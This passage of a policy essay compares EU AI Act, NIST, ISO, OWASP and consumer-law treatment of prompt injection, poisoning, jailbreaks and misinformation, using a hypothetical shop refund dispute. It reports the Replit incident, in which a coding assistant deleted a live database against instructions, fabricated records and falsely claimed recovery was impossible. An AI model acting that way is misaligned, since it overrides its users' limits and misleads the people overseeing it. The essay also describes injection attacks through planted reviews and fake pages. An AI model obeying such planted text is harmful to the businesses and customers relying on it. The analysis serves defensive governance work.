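Planted falsehoods are even harder to classify. Suppose the agent checks qualifications online, and an applicant has set up a convincing website for a nonexistent university. The agent reads the site correctly and accepts its claims as true. It is debatable whether the applicant has exploited a vulnerability, and the paragraph's definition of data poisoning covers only training data. Paragraph 4 might apply instead, as it includes errors in the environment where the system operates. Courts have not settled any of this because the duties do not apply yet.

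The division also complicates testing. Machine learning researchers often use "robustness" for resistance to both attacks and accidents, while the Act puts attacks under "cybersecurity". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is an attempt to bridge this gap between its two audiences, lawyers and engineers.

 The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness under paragraph 2, which mentions cybersecurity only by implication, among "any other relevant performance metrics".

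### Which systems, and from when

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery, and an AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product those laws cover. An ordinary office assistant or customer service chatbot is in neither group, so Article 15 does not protect its users.

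The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The new date for Annex I systems is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its preamble that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply and the national bodies that oversee compliance were both late.

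According to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to Annex I products where other EU law gives equal or better protection. The rules on attacks for those products may therefore be in a law other than the AI Act.

One addition to the Act comes much closer to a rule on jailbreaks. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as general systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. Parliament and the Council explain in the preamble that providers must account for users who get round the safeguards without significant technical modification, and must respond when they learn this has happened. They mention refusal training, classifiers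 and abuse detection as possible measures.

Companies and people who use these systems violate the ban if they deliberately get past the safeguards, but not if they generate the material by accident. The same output can result either way, so deciding whether a user broke the law requires evidence of what they were trying to do.

### The largest models

Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

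That last duty mainly covers theft and sabotage. A company could guard its model's weights perfectly and still sell a model that follows instructions hidden in an email. Jailbreaks come under the duty to reduce systemic risk, and the EU's code of practice for these models calls for safety measures that withstand them. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it as a recognised way to show that they comply with Article 55.

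The code focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A campaign that used a model to manipulate voters might fall under the last of these. A planted email that makes an assistant leak one company's files probably would not fall under any of them, even though the same weakness in the model could affect thousands of companies.

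### Marking content and policing platforms

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. It also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output, according to the amended law as copied in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that a code of practice on marking is voluntary.

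The duty to mark text does little against misinformation campaigns, because a mark does not show whether the text is true and someone running a campaign with an open model can leave out the mark.

The Digital Services Act addresses deliberate manipulation more directly. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and public debate. They must consider intentional manipulation, such as fake accounts and automated abuse, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. Smaller hosting services have lighter duties, but they must still let people report illegal content and must act on sufficiently clear reports to keep their protection from liability.

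However, false statements are often legal. The page with the wrong closing time for the polling station on Mill Road might break a country's election law, but a page that exaggerates the dangers of coffee would not. A small host could leave the coffee page up even after a complaint, and a chatbot could keep retrieving it.

### NIST and ISO

In the United States, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework sets out a voluntary procedure in which organisations assign responsibilities, work out where a system could do harm, measure the risks and then manage them. NIST lists "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" as separate qualities of a trustworthy system. Accidents fall mostly under the first and attacks under the second, a division similar to the one in Article 15.

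NIST's 2024 generative AI profile applies the framework to models that produce text and images. Three of its 12 risk categories are relevant here. *Confabulation* is NIST's term for hallucination, *information security* covers prompt injection and data poisoning, and *information integrity* covers false content, including large disinformation campaigns. An organisation that followed the whole profile would therefore consider both deliberate attacks and unintentional errors.

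NIST describes attacks in detail in a separate taxonomy, AI 100-2. A manager who uses only NIST's framework would learn that attacks are a risk but not what a capable attacker can do. Such documents are often poorly connected. For example, Invicti lists nine frameworks to which OWASP matched its 2026 risks, including NIST's framework and its generative AI profile but not AI 100-2.

Misinformation has become politically contested. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation from its AI risk framework. If NIST does so, companies that rely on the framework will have less official guidance on misinformation campaigns, though the guidance on prompt injection would not change.

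ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. To comply, the organisation must write a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can then certify that it meets the standard. The standard sets no maximum error rate or attack success rate, so a certificate is evidence that a company has a process for managing risk, but not that its assistant can resist prompt injection. The standard's most useful provision for dealing with attacks may be a control that requires organisations to divide responsibilities among themselves, their suppliers and their customers.

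### How OWASP sorts the risks

OWASP's lists are also voluntary, but more specific to language models. The 2026 edition lists prompt injection first, data and model poisoning fifth, and misinformation seventh.

"Misinformation" there still mainly means unintended false output. Infosecurity Magazine reports hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data as the causes. A propagandist could also cause such output, but the entry is not about propagandists, and no other entry is devoted to misinformation campaigns.

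A legitimate user can cause what OWASP calls prompt injection, so intent does not reliably distinguish the entries. The third entry, excessive agency, applies regardless of intent. It covers damaging actions that an agent takes because it has too many tools or permissions, or too much freedom to act, whether its output was mistaken or manipulated.

For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared its members' votes with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. According to Invicti, the two differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. Voters put prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

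OWASP attributes the low incident count to security teams, which it says work so hard to prevent injection that few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count cannot confirm it, because it would also be low if injections were rare, if victims failed to notice them, or if investigators recorded them as something else.

Misclassification could cause a large undercount of injection attacks. Suppose a database has 1,000 incidents filed as false output and 20 filed as injection. If attackers used injection to cause 5% of the first group, the true number of injections would be 70, three and a half times the recorded number. Correcting the error would reduce the count of false outputs by only 5%.

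### Should one team handle both?

In *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published in June 2026, OWASP argues that separate teams can no longer handle safety and security when an agent acts on live data by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. OWASP also links prompt injection to six of the ten risks on its separate list for agents.

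The report's example is a 2025 failure in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing. The assistant then invented thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. No attacker was involved, but an attacker who injected instructions could have used the same permissions to do the same damage.

The argument is sound for permissions, which limit the damage from both mistakes and attacks. But a single team would still need two kinds of test, because an assistant that reliably obeys "change nothing" in ordinary use may not resist someone looking for wording that defeats its training.

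OWASP also offers companies a way to decide whether they are ready for an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* describes a grid of four levels of governance and six types of deployment, which range from staff using unapproved AI tools to agents a company builds itself. At the lowest level of governance, a company has little logging and handles AI failures as generic IT incidents. At the highest, it monitors agents continuously and can switch them off. A company whose governance is too weak for its agent should either improve its controls or reduce the agent's permissions.

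### A false refund policy

A company can be held responsible for what its chatbot tells customers even when no special AI rule applies. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia decided a claim against Air Canada, whose chatbot had told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages.

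OWASP's 2025 list cites the case as an example of factual inaccuracy. But the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, and the tribunal did not need to find out why the chatbot went wrong.

Suppose an online shop in the EU has a similar assistant, built on another company's model. The shop accepts returns for 14 days, but the assistant tells a customer that she has 90. When she asks for a refund on day 30, the shop refuses. The assistant may have invented the figure, followed an instruction that an outsider planted in a product review, or found a fake help page that gives 90 days through a web search.

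| Cause | The shop | The model's provider | The platform that hosts or finds the outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | *Law:* must not mislead customers. *Voluntary:* connect the assistant to the real policy | *Law:* no AI Act duty about this particular answer. Its contract with the shop may add one | No part in the failure |
| Instruction planted in a review | *Law:* the same duty to customers. *Unsettled:* whether an attack excuses the shop | *Law:* adversarial testing, if the model has systemic risk. *Unsettled:* how much resistance the shop may expect | *Law:* must act on clear reports of illegal content. *Unsettled:* whether the instruction is illegal |
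| Fake help page | *Law:* the same duty to customers. *Unsettled:* whether trusting the page was careless | *Law:* no AI Act duty to check the page | *Law:* as above. The largest services must also assess manipulation |

The customer would most likely bring a claim against the shop in all three cases. EU consumer law does not require proof that a trader meant to mislead. In a 2015 case about the cable company UPC, the EU's Court of Justice held that even one wrong answer to one customer can be a misleading commercial practice.

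An attack might give the shop a defence if liability depends on reasonable care, as it did in the Air Canada case. But the shop would struggle to argue that an injection was unforeseeable, because OWASP has ranked prompt injection as the top risk for years. Blaming the fake page would be even harder, because the shop knew its own refund policy and could have made it the assistant's only source on refunds. Whether the shop could recover its loss from the model's provider would depend on their contract.

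The Digital Services Act would probably play only a minor role. A page that imitates the shop may infringe its trademark or amount to fraud, which gives the host a reason to remove it. A very large search engine has to consider manipulation of its results when it assesses systemic risks, but one lost refund is too small to count as one.

The result may change if the customer wrote the instruction herself. A customer who tricks the assistant into promising 90 days, like the man who got a dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a car for a dollar, has not been misled. The shop should not have to pay her, but it would need to prove what she did. The assistant's answers alone would not show whether she tricked it, so the shop would also need a record of her messages.

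### What gets lost between the rules

Current standards and laws therefore do cover attacks. Article 15 of the EU AI Act includes a paragraph on them, NIST has a taxonomy of them, and OWASP has several entries on them. The neglected cases fall between two categories. The clearest example is a false page with no hidden instruction, which may be neither an error in the model nor an attack on it. Ordinary assistants are another example, because the Act's high-risk rules don't cover them even when they can read a company's private files.

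EU rules on incident reporting differ in whether companies must address intent. Under NIS2, a cybersecurity law, a company's first warning must state, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act. The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and includes malfunctions whatever their cause. The code of practice for the largest models also calls for an analysis of the cause, including any safeguards that someone bypassed.

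Companies may have to report an incident before they know its cause. Help Net Security lists deadlines of four hours for major incidents under DORA, the EU's law for financial firms, and 24 hours for an early warning under NIS2. US state laws on frontier models allow 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A refund dispute would not meet any of these laws' reporting thresholds, so the shop would probably file it as a complaint without looking for an attacker.

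OWASP's June report warns against using disconnected risk categories and escalation paths for safety and security failures, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* (2026). Ariel Fogel, one of the report's leads, told a conference that shared monitoring data and incident plans help teams avoid misdiagnosing an ongoing failure.

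A shared plan works only if investigators have evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues noted that logs often cannot show whether a user was misusing a model or was confused by it. To investigate an injection, they also need the text the model received, its source and the tools the model then used. The shop could use these records to find the planted review and remove it. Otherwise, it might correct the assistant's answer about refunds but leave the instruction in place for the next customer.
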